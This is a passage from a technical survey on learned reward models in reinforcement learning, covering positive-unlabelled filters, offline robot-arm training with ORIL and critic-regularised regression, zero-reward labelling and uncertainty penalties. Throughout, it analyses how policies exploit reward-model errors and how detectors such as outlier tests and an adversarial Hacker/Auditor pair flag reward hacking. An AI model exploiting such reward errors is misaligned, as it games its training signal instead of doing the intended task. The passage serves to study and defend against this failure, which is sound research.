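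A discriminator trained with all the agent's states labelled negative, and with equal weight on the two sets, minimises its loss by outputting p(s)/(p(s) + u(s)). This is above 0.5 when u(s) is below p(s), which is the condition above for η = 0.5. With unlimited data, treating the agent's states as a mixture would therefore accept and reject the same states as treating them all as negative, so the advantage has to come from preventing memorisation when data are limited. The lifting results fit this explanation, since the positive-unlabelled filter without the correction did no better than the other baselines.

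### A fixed class prior and a changing policy

Xu and Denil point out that η should rise as the policy improves, but they keep it fixed throughout training. In imitation, η should rise because a better policy succeeds more often. For the reward filter, η is the share of states with reliable predictions, which doesn't necessarily rise with success. The annotations include random movement, so predictions may already be reliable for most of an untrained agent's states. The share may then fall if the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

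A low η can make the filter reject reliable states. Suppose 90% of the states in the buffer are reliable, and these are distributed exactly like the annotations. The formula then gives D = η/0.9 on the reliable states. This is 0.56 when η is 0.5, so they pass, but 0.44 when η is 0.4, so the filter rejects all of them.

If η is too high, the filter can accept unreliable states. Suppose the policy spends so much time on an exploit that only 20% of the buffer is reliable, while η is still 0.5. A discriminator that gives the annotated states high scores must then accept about half the buffer, so about 30% of the buffer would be unreliable states that pass the filter. The discriminator could also give the annotated states lower scores, which would risk rejecting good ones. In both cases, heavy exploitation makes the filter's assumptions less accurate when the filter is most needed.

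The ablation results in imitation learning show the same pattern. The discriminator classified nearly everything as failure when η was low and nearly everything as success when η was high. Xu and Denil chose η by trying several values. In simulation, they could compare the resulting policies using the true reward. A team without a true reward would need people to judge the policies, which brings back some of the annotation work that the method avoids.

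Small errors in η may matter less. Kiryo and colleagues tested values from 20% below the correct prior to 20% above it on four classification datasets. Setting the value too low hurt results more than setting it too high, and a slightly high value sometimes gave the best results. They suggest that a higher prior helps because it makes the correction apply more often, which reduces memorisation. But their unlabelled sets did not change during training, so these tests don't cover a prior that drifts as a policy learns. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) avoids the drift by applying the loss to a fixed collection of recordings, with η set to 0.5.

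Other work on positive-unlabelled learning has found problems even with fixed data. *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) argues that these risk estimators penalise errors on negative examples too weakly, which in this setting would leave unreliable predictions undetected. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) addresses cases where one class is rare and some positives in the unlabelled set are hard to tell from negatives. A policy that spends nearly all its time in one kind of state could produce both conditions.

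Xu and Denil suggest changing η on a schedule or estimating it repeatedly during training. They also derive a version of the risk that can use known failures alongside the positive and unlabelled data. With this version, a few recordings of a discovered exploit could help train the discriminator, although someone would have to identify them first.

### Familiar errors and useful new behaviour

Reward predictions can be wrong even for states that resemble the annotated ones. If an annotator made a mistake, or the reward model fitted some annotated states badly, the discriminator still treats those states as positive examples. The wrong-drawer failures in *CriticHack* show how serious such errors can be. The initial policy often opened the wrong drawer, so annotations of its behaviour would include many of these episodes. The filter would probably accept new ones, and a reward model that did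 not distinguish the drawers would continue to reward them.

The filter can also suppress correct predictions in states that the annotations don't cover. In Breakout, the best strategy sends the ball behind the wall of bricks, which Ibarz and colleagues' demonstrator never did. A filter trained on similar recordings might remove the reward for that strategy when an agent discovered it, even if the reward model scored it correctly. Xu and Denil's experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem because their annotated data included episodes from a policy that had already mastered each task, so the agent could perform near-optimally without leaving familiar behaviour. A harder test would be to annotate episodes from only mediocre policies and check whether a new policy could surpass them.

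Setting the reward to zero also removes information about which way to go. An arm in an unfamiliar position receives zero reward whether it is moving towards the banana or away from it. The zero reward discourages exploits but can slow down an agent that has to pass through unfamiliar states to reach a good one. In Xu and Denil's tasks, annotations from all stages of training probably covered most of the route to the goal.

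### Later ways of detecting unreliable rewards

Robotics teams still use simple learned rewards. *PAKT* (2026), a system for assembly tasks such as inserting a memory module, trains a separate success classifier for each task and gives a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's output exceeds 0.85. A threshold like this removes low-confidence predictions of success, but it can't remove high-confidence false positives.

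Recent detectors for language models identify unfamiliar responses from a reward model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that the network computes before it outputs a score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) first records the representations of responses that the language model produced before reinforcement learning. It then measures how far each new response's representation lies from these using the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the original representations vary in each direction. A statistical test flags responses that are too far away to plausibly belong to the original group. In the paper's experiments, responses that exploited the reward model consistently appeared as outliers.

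This method needs no class prior because it describes the familiar group directly instead of separating it from a mixture. Xu and Denil considered a similar approach, in which a generative model of the annotated states would estimate how likely each new state was. They judged this too difficult for high-dimensional images and trained a classifier instead. The direct approach is more practical with a reward model's representations because they describe the input more compactly.

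*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses prediction error to detect unfamiliar responses. It trains a small network on unlabelled responses to reproduce the internal representations of a frozen reward model. The network is less accurate on unusual responses than on typical ones, so the method treats a large error as a sign that the reward may be unreliable and lowers that reward. It then picks the candidate response with the highest adjusted reward.

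Both methods depend on familiarity, so they can miss errors on ordinary responses and penalise good responses that are unusual. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, instead train a language model, the Hacker, to find weaknesses in a frozen reward model. Another network, the Auditor, learns to recognise the resulting exploits from the reward model's internal representations. The Auditor therefore has explicit negative examples and doesn't have to infer them from a mixture.

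Beigi and colleagues found that an Auditor trained on exploits in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. This suggests that different exploits produce similar patterns in the reward model's representations. The approach can learn to detect exploits that resemble normal behaviour, which a familiarity test would miss, but only if the Hacker finds those exploits or others with similar patterns.

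## Simulated robot arms trained offline from a few annotated episodes

Xu and Denil's filter had to work while the agent's behaviour changed throughout training. Offline training uses a fixed set of recordings, so the mixture of good and bad experience stays the same and one reward model can score all of it in advance. But the policy can still choose actions that aren't in the recordings, and it can't try them during training and learn that they fail. In late 2020, two DeepMind projects studied this setting with the same simulated robot arm.

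### Demonstrations against unlabelled episodes

The first project, *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, introduced offline reinforced imitation learning (ORIL). In ORIL, a reward model learns to distinguish demonstrations from unlabelled episodes and then scores every recorded frame. An offline algorithm trains a policy using these scores as rewards.

The arm worked in a basket 20 cm square, and two low-resolution cameras provided the only view of the objects. The four tasks were putting an object into a box, inserting an object, sliding one and stacking a banana. The true reward was 1 at each step where the task was solved and 0 otherwise. The dataset for each task held 8,000 episodes, which Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) had recorded in *Critic Regularized Regression* from three training runs of another agent. The ORIL team gave each successful episode a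 1 in 16 chance of becoming a demonstration, which produced 161 to 298 demonstrations per task. The remaining successes and all the failures went into the unlabelled set.

A classifier that separates these two groups perfectly gives a reward of 0 to every unlabelled success, the same error that Xu and Denil found in GAIL. ORIL reduces this error by distorting the images during training and by keeping half of the unlabelled episodes out of reward learning, so that the model cannot memorise them as failures. It also uses either the positive-unlabelled loss or TRAIL, a constraint based on the first 10 frames of each episode, when nothing relevant to the task has happened yet. If the model scores early demonstration frames above early unlabelled ones, it must be using an irrelevant difference, and a reversed loss on those frames discourages this.

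The table gives average returns over three training runs for two of the tasks.

| Training method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Imitation of all episodes | 103 | 210 |
| Reward 1 for demonstrations and 0 for the rest, no reward model | 58 | 208 |
| Reward model without either special loss | 173 | 232 |
| Reward model with TRAIL | 224 | 178 |
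| Reward model with positive-unlabelled loss | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

With the positive-unlabelled loss, ORIL beat the better form of imitation by 18% in the slide task and 22% in stacking. The team describes its results as close to those of the true reward. This is fair for stacking, where ORIL reached 86% of the true-reward return, but generous for the slide task, where it reached 69%. The special losses did not reliably improve results, since TRAIL lowered the stacking return by 54.

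Adding unlabelled episodes generally helped ORIL, even when many of them were poor. When the team doubled the dataset for a simulated walking task by adding episodes from bad policies, ORIL's score stayed about the same (829 before, 836 after), while the score from imitating all episodes fell from 396 to 248. In a harder task, making a humanoid run, ORIL's score fell 27%, so its rewards didn't screen out all the bad behaviour.

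### Ways of labelling the recordings

Konyushkova and colleagues used the same four tasks and the same kind of store to compare several ways of making labels for a reward model. Each episode ended 20 steps after success, or after 400 steps if the arm never succeeded. About half the episodes were available for reward learning, and they trained the policy on the whole store.

Suppose an episode lasts ten steps and the banana is in place from step 8 onwards. The table shows the labels the episode receives if it is annotated and if it isn't.

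| Labelling rule | Annotated episode | Unlabelled episode |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| Flat | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Time-guided, cut-off after step 6 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Time-guided, refined (invented predictions) | 0 0 0 0 0 .1 .5 .9 .9 .9 | 0 0 0 0 0 .1 .5 .9 .9 .9 |
| Timestep annotations only | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 | not used |
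| Timestep annotations plus zeros | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |

ORIL starts from the flat rule, which needs only a success label for the episode but mislabels seven of the ten steps in the example. Konyushkova and colleagues also tested the flat rule without a reward model, training the policy directly on the flat labels. This version adapts an online method called SQIL.

The time-guided rule needs the same success labels. All demonstrations share one cut-off time, t₀, so the labels are wrong wherever an arm succeeds much earlier or later than usual. In these recordings, counting back 20 steps from the end of each demonstration would have found the moment of success almost exactly, but demonstrations in a real dataset may not end a fixed number of steps after success.

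It may seem odd that a reward model can learn anything useful when the unlabelled successes all have zeros. The time-guided loss averages separately over early demonstration steps, late demonstration steps and unlabelled steps. Suppose a kind of frame makes up a share a of the late demonstration steps, b of the early ones and c of the unlabelled ones. With unlimited data, the best prediction for it is

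r̂ = a / (a + b + c).

For example, suppose demonstrations last 200 steps, unlabelled episodes average 300 steps, and half of the unlabelled episodes succeed. With a cut-off after step 160, frames of the finished task make up half of the late demonstration steps but only 3.3% of the unlabelled steps. The predicted reward for these frames is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.033), or 0.94, despite the false zeros. The opening frames get 0 because they never appear among the late steps.

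The flat rule's formula compares shares of all demonstration steps with shares of unlabelled steps. The finished task scores 0.10/0.133, or 0.75, and the first 20 frames of an episode score 0.10/0.167, or 0.60. The flat rule therefore gives the policy a much weaker incentive to finish the task.

The time-guided rule's main mistake is to label the 20 steps just before success as 1 too. If those frames are as rare in the unlabelled set as frames of the finished task, they also score 0.94. But if failed episodes often get stuck at that point, and such frames make up 20% of the unlabelled steps, the score falls to 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. In this case, the zero labels given to the unlabelled steps correct some of the error in the demonstration labels.

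### Two models that label each other's data

Iterative refinement splits the data in half and trains a reward model on each half, using the time-guided labels. Each model's scores then replace the labels in the other half, and the process repeats.

If q is the score from the other half's model, the new loss for a frame is

−q log r̂ − (1 − q) log(1 − r̂),

which is smallest when r̂ equals q. The refined labels in the table are the same for both versions of the episode, because the model producing them has never seen it and doesn't know whether it had a success label. This is the first point at which an unlabelled success can receive a positive label.

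A new model that fitted its labels exactly would only reproduce the previous generation's predictions. Any benefit must therefore come from imperfect fitting, which can smooth out errors that vary from frame to frame but won't remove errors that both halves share, such as the high score for steps just before success. The results are consistent with this. Refinement barely changed the best policies but improved those whose reward models had poorly chosen settings, so the choice of settings mattered less.

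### Results with few annotations

The annotated episodes were all successes. Konyushkova and colleagues report the outcomes as learning curves, with three training runs per experiment.

Imitating the demonstrations scored between one third and two thirds as high as the same offline algorithm did with the true reward. Flat labels without a reward model worked well in the box task but did worse than imitation in the insertion and slide tasks. ORIL clearly beat imitation. The refined time-guided labels were among the best methods in all four tasks and in several cases scored almost as high as the true reward did.

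Timestep annotations alone sometimes did no better than imitation, and in only one task they matched the method that also gave the unlabelled episodes zero reward. With the zeros, 16 to 47 annotated episodes were enough to come close to the results obtained with the true reward. The zeros probably helped because a model trained only on successes learns little about failure, which is also why *RoboReward* created artificial failures. The episodes labelled zero supply examples of failure, along with some mislabelled successes.

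Konyushkova and colleagues then doubled the number of timestep annotations three times, reaching between 128 and 376 annotated episodes per task. Training on annotations alone improved substantially but seldom caught up with adding zeros, which worked about equally well at every level of annotation. The explanation above would account for this, because extra successful episodes help the reward model identify success more precisely but still include few failures. The next case concerns why wrong zeros often do so little damage to the policy.

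Based on these comparisons, a team with 200 to 300 demonstrations can do without timestep annotations, but a team with 20 to 50 should annotate them step by step.

### Annotations spent on choosing a model

The counts above do not include the annotations used to select the reward models. Konyushkova and colleagues trained many of these models, varying the cut-off time, learning rate, batch size and type of regularisation. To compare them, they sampled more episodes from the unlabelled data and annotated every step. They used this validation set for both the methods with success labels and those with timestep annotations.

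| Task | Success-labelled | Timestep-annotated for training | Timestep-annotated for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 181 | 28 | 89 |
| Insertion | 199 | 16 | 101 |
| Slide | 206 | 19 | 76 |
| Stack banana | 371 | 47 | 59 |

The method with timestep annotations and zeros used 95 to 117 annotated episodes per task in total, so selection took more annotation than training in every task, and more than six times as much for insertion. At the 500 frames a minute that Cabi and colleagues' tool allows, one person would need up to 81 minutes to annotate the selection set for insertion, compared with 13 for the training set. This is still little work for a store of 8,000 episodes, of which less than 1.5% were annotated. But the success-label methods still used some timestep annotations, and 16 annotated episodes would not have been enough to reproduce the insertion result.

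Konyushkova and colleagues also needed a suitable measure for selecting a model. They tried accuracy and recall (the share of true successes that the model finds) and rejected both. If 5% of steps are successes, a model that predicts failure everywhere is 95% accurate, and one that predicts success everywhere has perfect recall. Validation loss was no better, because the artificial labels biased it. The team settled on precision, the share of predicted successes that are real, and on two measures that combine precision with recall.

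All three measures correlated with the final policy's return, but too weakly to identify the best reward model in advance. Very high scores reliably went with good policies. Low scores were less informative, and in the insertion task some ORIL reward models with low scores still led to good policies. The published learning curves show the best of the models that the three measures selected, so they may overstate what a team would achieve by choosing one model without testing its policy.

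Tien and colleagues found a similarly loose link for reward models trained on preferences. Here, one likely reason is that the measures count misclassified frames, whereas policy learning depends only on which available action leads to more reward. A model that scores every frame 0.2 too high misclassifies some frames but barely changes how the actions compare.

### Imitating good actions or following the value estimate

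Konyushkova and colleagues trained their policies with critic-regularised regression (CRR), the algorithm that Wang and colleagues introduced. For comparison, they also used D4PG, an older algorithm that was not designed for offline training. Both algorithms learn a second network, the critic. Its output Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. With a learned reward, the critic trains towards the target

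r̂ + γQ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the recorded next state and a′ is the action the current policy would choose there. If nobody recorded a′ in such a state, Q(s′, a′) is a guess, and the guess feeds into other estimates.

D4PG changes the policy's action in whichever direction raises Q. CRR instead imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a higher estimated value. The advantage A(s, a) is the value of the recorded action minus the average value of actions sampled from the current policy. CRR maximises the average of

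f × log π(a | s)

over the recorded states and actions. In one version, f is 1 when A is positive and 0 otherwise. In another, f is exp(A/β), with a cap of 20, where a smaller β makes the policy more selective. If f were always 1, CRR would be ordinary behavioural cloning.

For example, suppose that when the gripper is above the banana, the arm in the recordings lowers it, holds still or pulls away. The critic values these actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the average value under the policy is 0.4. With β = 0.1, their weights are 7.4, 1 and 0.14, so the policy mostly learns to lower the gripper. Now suppose the critic wrongly assigns 0.9 to a violent sideways swing that appears nowhere in the recordings. D4PG can move the policy towards the swing, whereas CRR only trains it to imitate recorded actions.

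Konyushkova and colleagues trained both algorithms, D4PG and CRR, with the true reward and then with one of the learned reward models. With the true reward, D4PG reached reasonable scores in two tasks and low but non-zero scores in the other two. With the learned reward, D4PG failed to learn a useful policy in any task, while CRR performed about as well as it had with the true reward. Similarly, when the ORIL team trained an offline version of GAIL with D4PG, its returns were close to zero.

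### Possible explanations for D4PG's failure

Konyushkova and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation but say the question needs further investigation. They suggest that CRR should be less sensitive to reward errors because it uses the rewards only to train the critic, and its policy learns by a kind of imitation. Only the imitation distinguishes CRR from D4PG, since rewards also affect D4PG's policy only through the critic.

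The effect of the imitation can be made more precise. According to *How to Spend Your Robot Time* (2022), the exponential version of CRR moves the policy towards

π(a | s) ∝ π_b(a | s) exp(A(s, a)/β),

where π_b is the behaviour that produced the recordings. An action with no probability under π_b keeps none, whatever its estimated value. For recorded actions, errors have a limited effect. If reward errors shift each advantage by at most δ, the relative weight of two actions changes by a factor of at most exp(2δ/β). With δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, that factor is 2.7. An algorithm that always seeks the highest value can switch from one action to another because of an arbitrarily small error.

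But D4PG's failure may have little to do with the reward model. *How to Spend Your Robot Time* notes that standard algorithms can exploit errors in the critic during offline training, because they receive no data on the true outcome of the actions they select. This can happen even with a perfect reward. Wang and colleagues compared D4PG with CRR on the true reward, and D4PG did about as well on easy tasks, scoring 939 against CRR's 936 in simulated walking. On a humanoid running task, D4PG scored 1, CRR up to 586 and plain imitation 382. D4PG and CRR used the same type of critic, although their network sizes also differed.

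The learned reward could have made a fragile algorithm like D4PG fail in at least two ways. The policy may have found states that the reward model overrated, or the critic's errors may have grown with a noisier training signal. One could tell these apart by running the D4PG policy and scoring its episodes with the reward model. High scores would show that the policy exploited the reward model, while low scores would suggest that the critic was at fault. Konyushkova and colleagues report only the true scores, so their result establishes that D4PG failed with this learned reward, but not that it exploited the reward model.

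D4PG does not always fail in this role. Cabi and colleagues used it to train a successful lifting policy offline from sketched rewards. They had annotated more episodes, including failures by earlier policies, and their dataset was more than four times as large.

A bad reward can mislead CRR too, although CRR does guard against actions missing from the recordings. Its target policy has the same form as the formula for light optimisation in *CriticHack*, with the recorded behaviour as the starting point. If the recordings contain many episodes in which the arm opens the wrong drawer, and the reward model scores them highly, CRR will imitate them more often. Wang and colleagues also found that, as training continues, CRR's critic tends to overestimate poor recorded actions relative to the policy's own, so CRR gradually copies more of them.

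### Good policies from meaningless rewards

When a policy trained on an imperfect reward performs well, the recordings may explain its performance more than the reward does. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. On many datasets, agents trained on these rewards outperformed plain imitation, and a few outperformed agents trained on the true reward.

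Li and colleagues explain this with a small grid world in which an agent must reach a key and avoid lava. Recording stops when the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. Many offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning that they assign low values to situations the data don't cover, including whatever would come after a recording that stops early. The policy therefore learns to choose actions that are followed by long recordings. The longest recordings lead to the key, so the policy learns the right behaviour even when the reward is zero everywhere.

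The effect depends on what people chose to record. It disappeared in a running task where every recording had the same length, and it weakened when the recordings came from many different policies, because the agent then had many ways to stay within the data. More varied data can therefore make an offline agent more sensitive to reward errors, which complicates the advice to collect as much varied experience as possible. Cabi and colleagues' results had seemed to support that advice.

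Konyushkova and colleagues' recordings could have helped CRR in this way, since episodes shorter than 400 steps are nearly always successes. Li and colleagues did not test CRR. The most similar of the five algorithms they tested, implicit Q-learning (IQL), also weights recorded actions by estimated advantage. On 15 simulated manipulation tasks, IQL's success rate fell gradually as the rewards became less accurate, and in many cases IQL was not much worse than imitation even with the wrong rewards.

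The experiments with flat labels partly test whether the recordings alone could explain the good results. In ORIL's slide task they could not, since CRR scored 58 with flat labels and 214 with a learned reward. In stacking, training with flat labels scored 208, almost the same as imitating all episodes, and a learned reward added another 49. The box task is less clear because flat labels already worked well there. Unlike random rewards, flat labels still carry information about which episodes succeeded. Li and colleagues recommend training on deliberately wrong rewards as a standard control, but neither DeepMind project reports one for these tasks.

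### Offline training with learned rewards in 2026

Recent robotics work still weights recorded actions. In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask annotators only whether a stretch of video shows progress, regression or stagnation. They train a reward model on these labels and use it to adjust the weight of recorded actions during offline training, so that the policy learns less from the poor ones.

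Cao and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether such methods tolerate a weaker reward model. For two assembly tasks lasting several minutes, they trained policies to imitate recordings, giving more weight to actions followed by an increase in predicted progress. Within each comparison, all policies started from the same parent policy and were trained on the same recordings.

| Weighting of the recorded actions | Model aeroplane | Model car |
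|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Weaker reward model (SARM2) | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Cao and colleagues' reward model | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Weighting by the weaker model did not improve on plain imitation, but it did not do dramatically worse either, as expected from a method that can only reweight what the robot has already done. In a second round, where all the new recordings were successes, weighting by Cao and colleagues' model led to 17 successes in 24 trials, compared with 11 for plain imitation. Over both rounds, their model's weighting succeeded in 31 of 48 trials and plain imitation in 21 of 48, which suggests a real benefit but could still be luck.

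In their offline reinforcement learning experiments, Cao and colleagues trained the critic with IQL and improved the policy with BPPO. They compared four reward models whose errors they had measured on 50 other tasks. In both tasks used for policy training, a reward model with a smaller error always led to equal or higher success. This is weak evidence, with only four models and 12 to 20 trials per policy, but it suggests that reward accuracy matters offline even when the algorithm tolerates some reward errors.

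Reward-model errors did more harm in online training, in a test reported by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026). *Dream2Reward* describes a reward model that learns from successful recordings alone. It predicts how the scene should change over the next half second and rewards the robot for changing it in that direction and by that amount. The test compared this model with Tan and colleagues' Robo-Dopamine, using a single camera and keeping both models frozen. The training algorithm, SAC, optimizes the policy directly against the value estimate, as D4PG does.

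On a task of closing a microwave door, the policy exploited the Robo-Dopamine reward model. Among the fifth of checkpoints with the highest predicted reward, the success rate averaged 0.5% with Robo-Dopamine and 100% with Zhang and colleagues' model. The policy could therefore follow the value estimate and still succeed when the reward was good and the robot could try its actions. New experience can correct a critic's errors about untried actions, but not the errors in a frozen reward model.

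Robo-Dopamine had already done poorly on recordings. On 400 real-robot episodes from other tasks, it ranked a random success above a random failure only 41% of the time, worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues also report better offline policies with their model on four tasks with a real arm. They adjusted the policy along the critic's gradient, so at least one newer offline method still uses the approach that failed with D4PG.

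## Giving unlabelled experience zero or deliberately low rewards

Critic-regularised regression keeps a policy close to recorded actions, but a reward model can still overrate some of those actions. Designers can guard against this by setting rewards so that they tend to err low rather than high. The simplest way is to do without a reward model. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept the true rewards on annotated steps and gave every unlabelled step the lowest reward the task allows, which they set to 0 by rescaling. They trained policies with conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline algorithm that lowers the critic's estimates for actions missing from the recordings.

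### Why wrong zeros can do little harm

A step with a wrong reward still correctly shows which state follows which action. If an unlabelled recording shows that a corridor leads to a junction, and a labelled one shows the goal beyond that junction, the critic can learn that the corridor is valuable.

The zeros also distort the rewards less than one might expect, because the critic fits the average label. If a kind of step has true reward r and a fraction f of its recorded copies are annotated, its average label is f × r. For example, if annotators score a random 1% of all steps, a success worth 1 averages 0.01 and a failure worth 0 averages 0. Every reward shrinks by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same.

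Giving unlabelled steps zero reward causes harm when the labelled fraction f varies between steps. A mediocre step with a reward of 0.3 averages 0.15 if half its copies are labelled, while an excellent step with a reward of 1 averages 0.01 if only 1% are, so the critic assigns the mediocre step a higher value.

Yu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the trained policy's return that contains this cost, which they call reward bias:

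bias = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ (d₀ − d)(1 − f) r.

The sum runs over all state-action pairs, and d₀ and d measure how often the recorded behaviour and the trained policy visit each pair. If f is the same everywhere, the bias is negative whenever the policy improves on the recordings, so it does no harm. The bound also contains a sampling error, which comes from having too few transitions and shrinks as unlabelled data are added. The sampling error grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and the bias with 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 these factors are 10,000 and 100, so accepting wrong rewards in return for more data makes most sense in long tasks.

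### Zero labels against learned rewards

Yu and colleagues compared giving unlabelled steps zero reward with labelling them using a reward model trained on the annotated steps, and used CQL for both. In the first four rows below, about 10,000 expert steps had rewards and about a million steps had none. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and in the mazes a four-legged robot earns a reward only at the goal. The last row gives the average success rate, in per cent, across four tasks (opening and closing a door and a drawer), with each task's unlabelled data taken from the other three.

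| Task and unlabelled data | Annotated data only | Learned reward | Zero labels | Zero labels, reweighted | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random behaviour | 77.1 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 81.5 | 86.1 |
| Hopper, medium-quality behaviour | 77.1 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 78.3 | 64.6 |
| Medium maze | 17.2 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| Large maze | 0.7 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 47.1 | 50.2 |
| Door and drawer | 33.4 | 41.0 | 56.4 | 71.2 | 59.4 |

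The reweighted version gives more weight to unlabelled steps that the critic values highly compared with the annotated ones. This reduces the bias because it favours data close to what the policy will do.

Yu and colleagues attribute the advantage of zero labels over learned rewards to the direction of the errors. Where rewards are never negative, a zero label can't be too high, so the policy gains nothing by seeking out wrongly labelled steps. A reward model errs in both directions, and the policy moves towards the overestimates. This argument is plausible, but the scores don't test it directly, because a policy also scores 0 in a maze if the reward model gives it no useful signal.

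The largest gains came in the mazes, where the zeros were mostly correct because the unlabelled recordings led to places other than the goal. The evidence from the door and drawer tasks is weaker than it appears. About 60% of the shared data there satisfied the target task and so wrongly received zeros, but most of that figure comes from the two closing tasks, because the door and drawer start closed in the recordings of other tasks. Annotated data alone already gave 99% success at closing the drawer, while zero labels reached 12% at closing the door, compared with 99% for the learned reward.

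The advantage of zero labels also depends on how scarce annotations are. In Hopper with medium-quality unlabelled data, doubling the expert annotations to 20,000 steps raised the score from 51.7 to 96.7 with the learned reward and from 64.4 to 99.2 with zero labels.

### When zero labels fail

Labelling extra data with zero reward hurts performance when the data bring little new information. In Hopper, adding random zero-labelled data to medium-quality annotated data lowered the score from 28.7 to 9.9. In door opening with 152,000 annotated steps, adding zero-labelled data from other tasks lowered success from 15% to 0%. For a simulated walker that had to jump and received a graded reward at every step, adding zero-labelled data lowered the score from 1,575 to 1,036.

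The amount of unlabelled data matters too. Yu and colleagues combined 10,000 annotated steps of random hopping with 10,000 unlabelled expert steps. Giving the unlabelled steps zero reward produced a score of 10.0, compared with 71.9 using their true rewards. With a million unlabelled expert steps, the scores were 97.0 and 102.8.

The last pair is striking because nearly all the good hopping carried a reward of 0. Yu and colleagues attribute such results to the conservative algorithm, which stays near the recorded behaviour and benefits when that behaviour is good. Li and colleagues' experiments with meaningless rewards support this explanation. So does a test on the door and drawer tasks, where the behaviour in the shared data mattered more than the accuracy of its labels. Yu and colleagues varied how much of that data satisfied the target task. When 50% did, average success was 54%. When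 5% did, far more of the zero rewards were correct, but success fell to 21%.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Zero labels discard everything a reward model has learned. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the prediction but lower it where the annotations give little support. Their method, Provable Data Sharing (PDS), describes each state-action pair by a list of d numbers, φ, and predicts its reward as a weighted sum φᵀθ̂. The policy receives

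r̃ = max{0, φᵀθ̂ − α√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)}, with Λ = νI + Σ φφᵀ.

The sum in Λ runs over the annotated steps, I is the identity matrix, ν is a small constant that stabilises the fit, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If every step belongs to one of d separate kinds, the penalty for a kind with n annotations is α/√(n + ν). With α = ν = 1, the penalty is 0.5 for 3 annotations and 0.1 for 99.

The guarantee assumes a linear MDP, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in known features φ. Rewards must lie between 0 and a known maximum, and both datasets must cover what the best policy does. Let N₀ and N₁ be the numbers of annotated and unlabelled steps, and let C₀ and C₁ measure how well each set covers the best policy. With high probability, the trained policy falls short of the best return by at most

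A/(1 − γ)² × √(d³/(N₀C₀ + N₁C₁)) + B/(1 − γ) × √(d²/(N₀C₀)),

where A and B collect constants and slowly growing logarithms. The first term is the error from limited knowledge of transitions, which unlabelled data reduce. The second is the error from limited knowledge of rewards, which they don't. Adding 150,000 unlabelled steps to 50,000 annotated ones with the same coverage halves the first term and leaves the second almost unchanged. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies the same setting with more flexible kernel functions.

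The penalty the theory requires can be too large to use. With 1,000 annotations spread evenly over ten kinds of step, rewards between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, Hu and colleagues' formula gives α ≈ 8.2. The penalty for each kind is then about 0.82, so a predicted reward of 0.8 becomes 0 even though that kind of step has 100 annotations.

For neural networks, Hu and colleagues therefore train ten reward models and measure uncertainty by their disagreement. In its basic form the reward is

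r̃ = max{0, μ − kσ},

where μ is the mean of the predictions, σ is their standard deviation and k is the penalty weight. At k = 0 this is plain prediction by the average model, and at a very large k it becomes zero labelling. The linear guarantee does not cover this version.

### Three transitions

Suppose a robot arm can end an episode in one of three ways. It can lift the banana with its usual grasp, which the annotations cover well; block the camera, which the reward model overrates; or use a new side grasp, which is slightly better than the usual one but absent from the annotations. Only the usual grasp keeps its true reward under zero labelling. The numbers in this example are invented.

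| Transition | True reward | Plain prediction (μ) | Disagreement (σ) | Zero label | Penalised, k = 1 | Penalised, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual grasp | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Blocked camera | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Side grasp | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Plain prediction values the side grasp correctly but overestimates blocking the camera, so the policy blocks the camera and earns 0.10. Zero labelling avoids that overestimate, and the policy chooses the usual grasp, which earns 0.80. But zero labelling also greatly underestimates the side grasp, rating it no higher than blocking the camera. If the banana lay where the usual grasp could not reach it, the policy would have no reason to prefer the side grasp to blocking the camera.

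The penalised prediction remains higher for the side grasp than for the blocked camera. At k = 1 the policy chooses the side grasp and earns 0.90. At k = 2 it returns to the usual grasp, because the larger penalty outweighs the side grasp's small advantage. Only values of k between 0.25 and 1.25 lead to the best choice, and the designers can't find that range without knowing the true rewards.

The penalty also works only if the models disagree about the blocked camera. If all ten make the same mistake and σ is 0.02, the penalised reward for blocking the camera is 0.91 even at k = 2. No penalty weight would then give the usual grasp a higher penalised reward.

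### Results with penalised rewards

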